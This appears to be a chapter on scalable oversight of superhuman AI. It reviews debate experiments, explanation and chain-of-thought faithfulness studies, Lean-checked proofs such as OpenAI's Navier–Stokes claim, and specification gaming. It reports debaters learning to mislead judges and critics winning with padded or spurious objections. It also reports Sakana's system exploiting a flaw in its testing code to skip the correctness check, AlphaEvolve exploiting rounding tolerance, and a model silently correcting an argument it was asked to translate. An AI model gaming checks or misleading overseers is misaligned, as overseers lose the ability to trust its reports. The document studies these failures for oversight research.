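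The early successes came mainly from reading tests in which the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) cites an accuracy of up to 88% for non-expert human judges on difficult reading questions. In such tests a debater can supply missing facts by quoting the text. An overseer facing a superhuman system often has the same facts but cannot interpret them, and experiments closer to that situation have had mixed results.

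Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 non-experts. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research.

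People who judged a debate were right 41.3% of the time before it and 57.6% afterwards. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI system that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. Questioning a capable system did not help when there was no opponent to challenge it.

Even with this improvement, people were still wrong more than 40% of the time. They started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Combining several judges' votes, giving more weight to confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgements were that confident.

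Results for AI judges varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The contrast with people is less clear than the paper's title suggests, because the larger models were much more accurate than people at the start and had less room to improve. When the researchers instructed models to start from a true or false belief, as people had, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve.

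*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for such differences, based on coding and logic problems. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to check. It had no effect in two pairings where the critic was no better than the judge. In those pairings, the judge checked much less for itself after hearing the critic and accepted the objection on the critic's word. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

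An overseer can't rely on the quality of the arguments instead. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that when debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. Models were more persuasive when they argued for the view they had earlier stated as their own, but in side-by-side comparisons their arguments against that view were rated higher for quality, particularly clarity and relevance. They also tended to choose the side that suited the judge's described persona over their own earlier view.

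### When debaters learn to mislead the judge

Debaters rewarded for winning have an incentive to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind using mathematics problems, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They rewarded a model whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solution. They knew the right answers but did not use them in this training.

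Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Keeping accuracy near its peak mattered more than raising the peak, since a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

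The critic could mislead the judge as well. In preliminary runs with no length limit, its objections kept getting longer until it won on almost every problem, although many of the solutions must have been correct. The judge was favouring length over substance. A limit of 150 words or fewer stopped this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches debaters to mislead the judge unless developers restrict them. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

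A weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the first model reply in an extra round made up for this. This conflicts with the finding that rebuttals add nothing, but that finding came from systems that had not been trained to win debates. Rebuttals may matter more once critics have learned to raise false objections.

Debate also has the same weakness as a vote among similar systems. A debater can point out only the flaws it can find, and two copies of a system may both miss the same one, as two copies of KataGo might with a looped group. Carro and colleagues saw a related effect when panels of seven AI judges discussed a debate before giving their verdicts. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels that mixed different models, but lowered it from 51% to 48% in panels of copies of one model, where judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

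## Do explanations show whether a strange answer is right?

In a debate, a second system attacks the answer. More often, the overseer gets only an answer and an explanation, either from the system itself or from researchers who have examined its internal workings. If right answers came with convincing explanations and wrong ones did not, the overseer could tell them apart by reading the explanations. The best evidence that people can understand a superhuman system's reasons comes from chess.

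### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Like AlphaGo, it combines a neural network with search. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero used but people did not, then tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

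When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a *direction* in those numbers, meaning a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying every number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They found each direction in three steps:

1. They collected positions in which the final version of AlphaZero chose a different move from a slightly weaker version, so that the choice probably reflected something it had learned late in training.
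2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and several lines that it had explored but rated clearly worse.
3. They calculated a set of weights, as many of them zero as possible, that scored the preferred line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. For ideas about preventing something, they reversed the comparison.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 for the preferred line and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 for a rejected line. A weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the others would separate the two lines, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The layer the researchers relied on most has 16,384 numbers. As a check, they applied the method to strategic themes people already know, and the resulting directions ranked new examples correctly 92% of the time.

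Many of the directions captured something familiar or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples, tested it on the rest, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

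To test for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's positions than from its activity on the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter, and fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both.

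The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each spent two hours solving puzzles based on three or four concepts, one hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and two hours solving new puzzles on the same concepts. The explanations gave moves and brief verdicts such as "White is better", but did not describe the concepts in words. The scores are anonymous, and the counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the number of puzzles each player saw.

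| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first and 24 of 52 later. All four improved, although the fourth player solved only one more. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's notes didn't give a wrong reason for it.

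Schut and colleagues describe no control group. The second set of puzzles was different from the first and may have been easier, and the players may have improved through practice or by getting used to AlphaZero's general style. When the researchers taught concepts to the earlier version of AlphaZero, they did compare the results with training on random positions. They could have made the same comparison for people by having a second group of grandmasters study random AlphaZero positions for an hour.

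### A queen move to the other side of the board

In one puzzle, White's pieces seemed active on the kings' side of the board, and the natural move was to capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to c1, on White's back row, to prepare for bringing it to c4 and shifting play to the other side. The grandmaster given the puzzle missed this idea and chose the rook capture, judging it to be White's only way to reach an equal position.

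AlphaZero's lines address some obvious objections. If Black brings the queen to e5, White's queen goes to c4, the players exchange a knight for a bishop, and White's queen captures on c6. In the main line, Black moves the king and White plays seven more moves to reach a better position. A grandmaster can test each move and look for improvements for Black, but the judgment that White is better at the end of the line still comes from AlphaZero.

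Neither the search for concepts nor the two filters test whether the preferred move is good. If AlphaZero preferred a mistake, the method would find a direction for whatever caused it. An earlier version of the program could learn that too, because it passes the test by matching its teacher's choices. An idea can be missing from human games because strong players know it is bad, so the novelty filter might even favour the mistake.

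Schut and colleagues guarded against this by choosing only puzzles in which AlphaZero's evaluation matched the results of games it played against itself and stayed about the same throughout the lines shown to the players. This probably removed many errors, but self-play can miss some, and years of it had not taught KataGo to handle looped groups. The grandmasters therefore studied moves that were very likely good. The researchers would have had to mix in bad moves with equally detailed lines to learn whether the grandmasters could reject them.

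The players' comments don't settle that question either. One player chose an attacking sacrifice, then called that choice "too emotional" after reading AlphaZero's quiet alternative. But an expert who expected the machine to be right might have said the same after reading a bad move.

In another position, AlphaZero advanced a pawn in a way that forced a draw. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move" because other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero assumes a strong opponent, so it rates an easy draw and a difficult one the same. The explanation let an expert see that the program's goal differed from a human player's. Recognizing such a difference is useful to an overseer, but it is easier than finding a flaw in the program's calculations.

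### What professional Go players learned

Go players have had years to learn from how machines play. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. The Go program KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the professional's move and after its own preferred move. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gives 52%, the professional scores 97.

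The scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that led to a sequence not found in earlier recorded games. After 2016, these novel moves tended to come earlier in the game, and they got better.

Go players became much better at departing from precedent, but their novel moves still scored slightly below their other moves. The study estimates that novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, narrowing the gap from 0.61 points before the change to about 0.09 afterwards. These estimates support a weaker claim than the one in Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, which reports that novel moves came to contribute more to decision quality than known ones.

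An obvious objection is that the professionals may simply have memorised the programs' openings. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of those moves rose too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
- Players made better replies immediately after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred moves, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped.
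- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dated just before 2016. The rise in novelty hardly changed, which suggests that players weren't just copying new sequences from the machines.

This is good evidence that memorisation was not the whole explanation, which is all the researchers claim. Players could still have memorised small patterns that fit many boards, or strong moves that were KataGo's second choice. Because KataGo is the standard, a player who adopted one of its misjudgements would also score higher.

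The Go study suggests that experts can learn from a superhuman system without following it blindly. They had years to try ideas in games, each of which ended with a clear result. An overseer who has an hour to judge one strange answer can't learn that way.

### Explanations that can be checked

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the answer is correct. In their main example, an AI system is asked whether any path leads through a maze, and it answers yes. A person who gets only that answer must trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can follow it and confirm the answer in seconds.

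Even this explanation can't show that an answer is wrong. If the path runs through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another path may exist. A small change to the question can also make it much less useful. Suppose the maze has three exits and the system must say which is nearest. A path to its chosen exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

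Most explanations in earlier experiments instead showed which facts had most influenced the system, for example by highlighting words. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A system that wrongly labels the review positive might highlight the praise. The highlighting looks sensible and correctly shows what influenced the system, even though the answer is wrong. A system can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and the person may then reject both.

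Checkable explanations can make even a poor system useful. In another of their examples, a person and a system each try to identify an image from 1,000 possible labels. The person is right 80% of the time and the system only 10%, but its explanations let the person recognise every correct answer. By accepting those and solving the rest alone, the person is right in

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

of cases. The system's average accuracy hardly matters here, because the person never has to rely on it.

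Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and each time the person and the system together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people check the answer, and the pair did better than either alone in only three. In those three, the pair also did better than either alone when people saw the system's answers and confidence without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations were checkable, when the results were already published. Correctly predicting the results of new experiments would be stronger support.

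Their argument also explains why an experiment that looks successful can mislead. If a system is more accurate than its users, even a meaningless explanation will raise their accuracy if it persuades them to accept more of the system's answers. The useful figures are the separate rates at which people accept right answers and wrong ones.

### Do explanations make people accept errors?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) reported both figures in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam and answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Five groups of 25 saw different kinds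 of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| A summary of the model's written reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

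The ratio is how much more often people accepted right answers than wrong ones. It works like the likelihood ratios in earlier calculations, and all five values are weak. One-sided arguments led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. People were best at rejecting wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, which fits the evidence that questioning a single advocate helps less than hearing a debate.

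Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct. The evidence for this is less clear for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of about seven points could easily be due to chance.

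Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, helped them understand how the system had reached its answer. They said the same of only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts, which DeepSeek R1 had produced while working out its answer. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and their judgments were correct 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and their judgments were correct 67% of the time.

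Feeling that they understood the reasoning was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Confusion was slightly informative. Based on the figures, about 56% of answers were wrong when people found the reasoning unhelpful, compared with about 45% when they found it helpful.

In a larger experiment, explanations had no measurable effect on people's accuracy. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the styles, although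 the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to do more harm.

GPT-4o was right only about 70% of the time in these tasks, and nobody can confirm from a student's study habits and family background that the student will pass. Fok and Weld's argument predicts that explanations will fail in such a task. Results are better where people have something to check against:

- In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations did not make people rely more on wrong answers. Participants could read the underlying evidence, and 64% of them opened both passages for every claim. Some used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.
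- *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that giving sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. It cautions that broken links or worthless sources would presumably not help.
- *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes scoring a model's justifications by whether they help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Improving that score required outside information suited to the subject.

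The best result for explanations alone comes from questions on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI system's answer with people who also saw an explanation by a language model. Explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. They also raised the share of wrong answers that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%, which still left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

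This result counts against Fok and Weld's view that written rationales for logical-reasoning questions can't be checked. They could reply that everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page, so a careful reader can test each step of an argument against the text. That is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to apply in advance because, as they acknowledge, whether an explanation can be checked depends on the reader's skill and time as well as on the task.

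Skill matters particularly when the system is superhuman. An argument that a specialist can check in a minute may be beyond anyone else, and a system far enough ahead may give arguments that even specialists cannot check. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of studies with clinicians, found that even with ordinary medical AI, they often could not reliably distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations often increased their trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but not always. An explanation may therefore help a doctor decide whether to use a system, but not which of its recommendations to reject.

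### Does written reasoning reflect the real cause of an answer?

Many language models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning reads like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, so an overseer may check it for mistakes. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents what produced the answer.

A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what led to its answer. Suppose a user adds to a physics question that their professor thinks the answer is C. The model might answer C because of that remark, yet justify it with a derivation that never mentions the professor. Palod and colleagues cite several studies that found such mismatches. They also cite experiments in which models reached correct answers after writing text that had no meaning to a reader, and others in which whether the reasoning was correct was only loosely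 related to whether the answer was.

Most users don't see a model's full reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead. A summary can leave out a warning sign even if the full reasoning is faithful. In their experiment, people who thought they might be able to solve a problem with more time correctly judged 62% of answers when shown the full reasoning and 52% when shown a summary, though the groups were small.

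An overseer can test whether a suspected cause affected the answer by changing one fact and asking again, as in the bail test. This doesn't require trusting the written reasoning. In the physics example, the overseer would delete the remark about the professor. The test works only for causes that the overseer thinks of, and only if the model's answers are stable enough that a different answer can be attributed to the changed fact.

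How much faithfulness matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. For a single answer, Fok and Weld consider it less important than whether the overseer can check the explanation. But a faithful explanation can help predict how the system will behave in other cases. If a system that diagnoses lung cancer bases its answer on a mark outside the lung, its past accuracy may depend on a quirk of one hospital's scans and may not carry over to another's. An explanation that described a tumour instead would hide that risk.

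A bad reason in a model's written reasoning, such as relying on the wrong patient's file, can be strong evidence of a problem. Finding no bad reason is much weaker evidence that the answer is sound, because the model may not have written down what influenced it.

Even a completely faithful record of an AI's reasoning can leave an error hidden. Kasparov could have learned from Deep Blue's log why the computer chose its 45th move in game 2, but not that the move allowed a draw, which he missed.

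## Can an answer be checked without being understood?

A test of Deep Blue's move would have helped Kasparov more than the computer's log. An overseer who can test an answer doesn't need the machine's reasons for it.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

A person could factor 8,633 into two smaller numbers by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each following prime until one goes in exactly. The first that does is 89, the 24th prime. Someone who is told that the answer is 89 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, even without knowing how it was found.

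The gap in difficulty between multiplying primes and factoring their product widens as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

Many mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases, so no single calculation can confirm them. Mathematicians settle these claims with a proof, in which each step follows from earlier ones. Checking the steps is usually easier than thinking of them, but a long proof can be too hard for people to check. Mathematicians can now have a computer check the steps.

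### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where every symbol has an exact definition. Lean is the one that AI companies have mostly used for their recent results. It works like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement, using formal definitions of every notion in it.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, which may use theorems already in Lean's library.
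3. Lean turns the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel confirms that each one follows, by fixed rules of logic, from earlier results or from axioms, which are assumptions accepted without proof.
4. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

A writer can also add new axioms or mark a gap with the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept the missing step for the time being. Anyone relying on the result has to check that the finished proof contains no such gaps and that its axioms are acceptable.

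People must also check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, which is true only because there are no such primes. A long theorem can hide the same problem if nothing satisfies all its conditions.

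Definitions can mislead too. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) showed that a file can change the meaning of a familiar symbol so that Lean accepts an equation that looks plainly false. The equation is true under the new meaning, so the kernel has made no mistake, but the standard tools of the time did not flag the change. Comparator, a tool listed in the Lean package directory, reduces this risk by comparing a proof with a statement fixed in advance and a list of permitted axioms. It can also run a second, separately written kernel.

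Reading the statement and its definitions takes far less work than reading the proof. A mathematician who could never follow a 100,000-line proof may still be able to confirm that it proves the right thing.

This kind of check used to take too much work for most people. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, writes that producing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Well-known Lean projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). AI systems can now write both the original proof and the formal version.

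### What OpenAI claimed about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* any outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a *blowup*, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

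On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations. Its manuscript, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, describes a fluid that starts at rest and reaches unbounded speed while its total energy stays bounded. The announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), presents the fluid as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches while a smooth outside force acts on it.

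The result depends on the force being smooth. Anyone can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it, but normally that force becomes infinite too, which makes the example worthless. In OpenAI's construction, the enormous terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

The official problem has four statements, and proving any one of them resolves it. OpenAI says it proved two, C and D, which assert a breakdown and allow a smooth force. Awan (2026) notes in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that the better-known question, about fluids with no outside force, remains open.

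About 10,000 copies of an unreleased OpenAI model worked on the problem in parallel and found the proof after 88 hours. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours writing and checking a formal version in Lean.

The speed of the answer surprised specialists more than the answer did. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already produced blowups in related equations by combining infinitely many layers of flow, Quanta reports, but the forces in their examples were not smooth. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to theirs. That similarity gave mathematicians a reason to take the claim seriously before they had checked it. It also shows why the formal definitions matter, since a careless definition of "smooth" could have turned the prize problem into one much closer to what people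 had already proved.

### Two proofs of one theorem

OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof together, and many people assumed that the Lean proof confirmed the manuscript. A month later, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the two differ.

They begin with the school-level theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked for a Lean version of the argument, the model instead returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that the translation had passed could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

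They found less elementary mismatches in OpenAI's work. One step in the manuscript takes a function *F* and solves an equation to get a new function. Lemma 8.6 bounds the new function's first *m* derivatives, provided that the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are bounded. The closest result in the Lean code requires bounds on the first *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*.

The difference comes from how the two arguments break *F* into waves. In the manuscript, controlling *m* + 4 derivatives means that the contribution of waves of frequency *k* shrinks like 1/*k*<sup>*m*+4</sup>. Taking *m* derivatives of the result multiplies this by *k*<sup>*m*</sup>, and solving the equation multiplies it by another *k*. That leaves 1/*k*³, which is small enough for the sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies to be finite. The Lean proof uses a slightly less efficient argument that ends with 1/*k*⁴, so it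 needs an extra derivative at the start.

The Lean version is therefore a weaker lemma, but the formal proof succeeds without the stronger one. In a second case, a limit on the effect of pressure, both the formula and the argument for it differ.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but argue that it gives no guarantee about the lemmas and reasoning in the manuscript. They do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, the Cambridge mathematician who led the team, thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

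The team also argues that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. The argument is about all possible texts, so people can still compare one manuscript with one piece of code, as the team did. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, suggests making such comparisons easier by giving each named idea in the text one formal definition and each step its own entry in the code.

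### What it meant that nobody could follow the proof

Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans" and needed serious rewriting. Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems*, called it technically correct but "borderline incomprehensible".

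Without a formal proof, the confusion would have been a reason for doubt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader gives such a claim a 50% chance of being true, and that false claims are twice as likely as true ones to have incomprehensible write-ups. Seeing an incomprehensible write-up then lowers the chance to 33%. If a complete Lean proof is 99 times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, seeing one as well raises the chance to 98%.

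Most of the remaining doubt concerns the formal statement and the assumptions, which people can examine without following the proof. Once the Lean proof existed, the difficulty of the manuscript was therefore little evidence of whether the theorem was true. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had a similar experience with a related result that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic obtained with AI. Quanta reports that he called the first AI-written proof he received the most horrendous he had ever read. They later had a version that Lean accepted.

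A checked answer still has drawbacks if people can't understand it. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that a certified answer isn't yet a solution, because mathematicians also want a proof they can understand and use to advance the subject. A more practical problem is that a mathematician who reuses Lemma 8.6 from the manuscript elsewhere is relying on a result that the Lean proof does not contain.

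Other mathematicians have started to supply the missing account. In November, Lei and Ren (2026) completed a two-part reconstruction of OpenAI's proof with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*. The first part builds a flow that nearly satisfies the equations but leaves an unwanted stress. The second adds small, rapidly oscillating pulses whose average effect cancels that stress, then repeats the correction until only a smooth force remains. Lei and Ren describe the papers as a readable account of the proof and claim no original contribution.

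Rewriting a proof tests it more severely than reading it does. But the person rewriting it may fix a faulty step, as GPT-6 Astra did with the polynomial, so a sound rewrite doesn't show that every line of the original was sound.

The theorem thus has strong formal support, and at least two outside mathematicians have worked through the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet approved it. Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in a recognised outlet and a wait of at least two years before the institute will consider a solution, so a decision can't come before September 2028. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

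Later claims have been harder to assess. OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in October, far more than specialists could work through at the rate they managed for this one. On 26 October it announced three further results, according to Hindustan Times, and published the AI's output for two of them. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof, but first wants to be convinced that it is correct. Until OpenAI releases it, outsiders can rely only on the company's word and the committee's eventual verdict.

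### A real discovery and a rediscovery

Mathematicians confirmed another AI result by reading it. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He suspected that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, and that grids of points come close to it.

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model produced a counterexample. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, nine mathematicians examined it, and Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard list of Erdős's problems, signed a paper confirming it.

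Press accounts of the result were less reliable, and a reader can check one of them by simple counting. The Korean news site OhmyNews reported that the best known arrangement of 100 points was a square grid with 180 pairs, and that the AI had raised this to 188. A 10-by-10 grid does have 180 pairs of neighbours. But if the unit is the distance of a knight's move in chess, the same grid has 288 pairs, 72 in each of four directions, so the old record can't have been 180. The actual discovery concerns ever larger sets of points and can't be checked by counting, so people had to check the argument.

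Bloom's support carried particular weight because he had exposed an earlier mistake. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed in a post that a model had solved ten open problems from Erdős's list. Within days, Bloom pointed out that the model had found solutions other people had already published, and the executive deleted his post.

A proof checker couldn't have caught this error, because it accepts any correct proof, whether or not the theorem is new. Who proved the theorem first doesn't matter to an engineer who only needs to use it, but it does matter to someone using the result to judge what the system can do, because finding a solution in the literature is much weaker evidence of superhuman ability than inventing one.

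Software can help spot rediscoveries. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewrote 95 published papers as 380 research proposals that looked new. Their program compared each proposal's individual claims with those of earlier papers. It rejected 97% of the disguised proposals, but only 1.5% of 400 AI-generated ideas that were new at the time.

The test was easier than real life in one respect, because each disguised paper's source was in a collection of at most 20 papers, while the solution to an old problem may be in an obscure journal under a different name. A rejection that identifies the source is strong evidence that the work isn't new, since anyone can read that source, but a pass may only mean that the program searched the wrong papers.

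### When the test is wrong

Most outputs have no formal proof. Developers instead write a test that scores each output, but a search for high scores will find outputs that exploit flaws in the test as readily as it finds good solutions.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects examples from researchers who use simulated evolution. In one project, some simulated creatures selected for speed grew very tall and fell over, which counted as fast movement. In another, a program meant to repair faulty software made a sorting routine return an empty list, which passed because the test checked only that nothing was out of order. In a third, a controller evolved to land aircraft applied a braking force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero. As a result, a landing that would have killed the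 pilot received a perfect score.

The same thing happens with language models. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had rewritten programs for graphics chips and made some of them 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users who tried the code found that one of the programs was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the testing code that let it avoid the check for correct results.

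Mathematicians ran into a subtler version of this when they used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly modifies programs to raise a score. Terence Tao, who tested it with Gómez-Serrano and two others in 2025, described a problem in which each point of a figure had to be the same distance from four other points. Their test allowed for tiny rounding errors, so AlphaEvolve placed many points almost on top of one another, which made the distances differ by less than the test could detect. The team had to put effort into designing tests that the system couldn't exploit, for example by using exact arithmetic.

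In each case, the output was surprising and the score was excellent. Anyone who looked only at the score could easily have mistaken some of the evolved solutions for insight. This is a more extreme form of the optimizer's curse, because the error in the winning score can be as large as the flaw allows.

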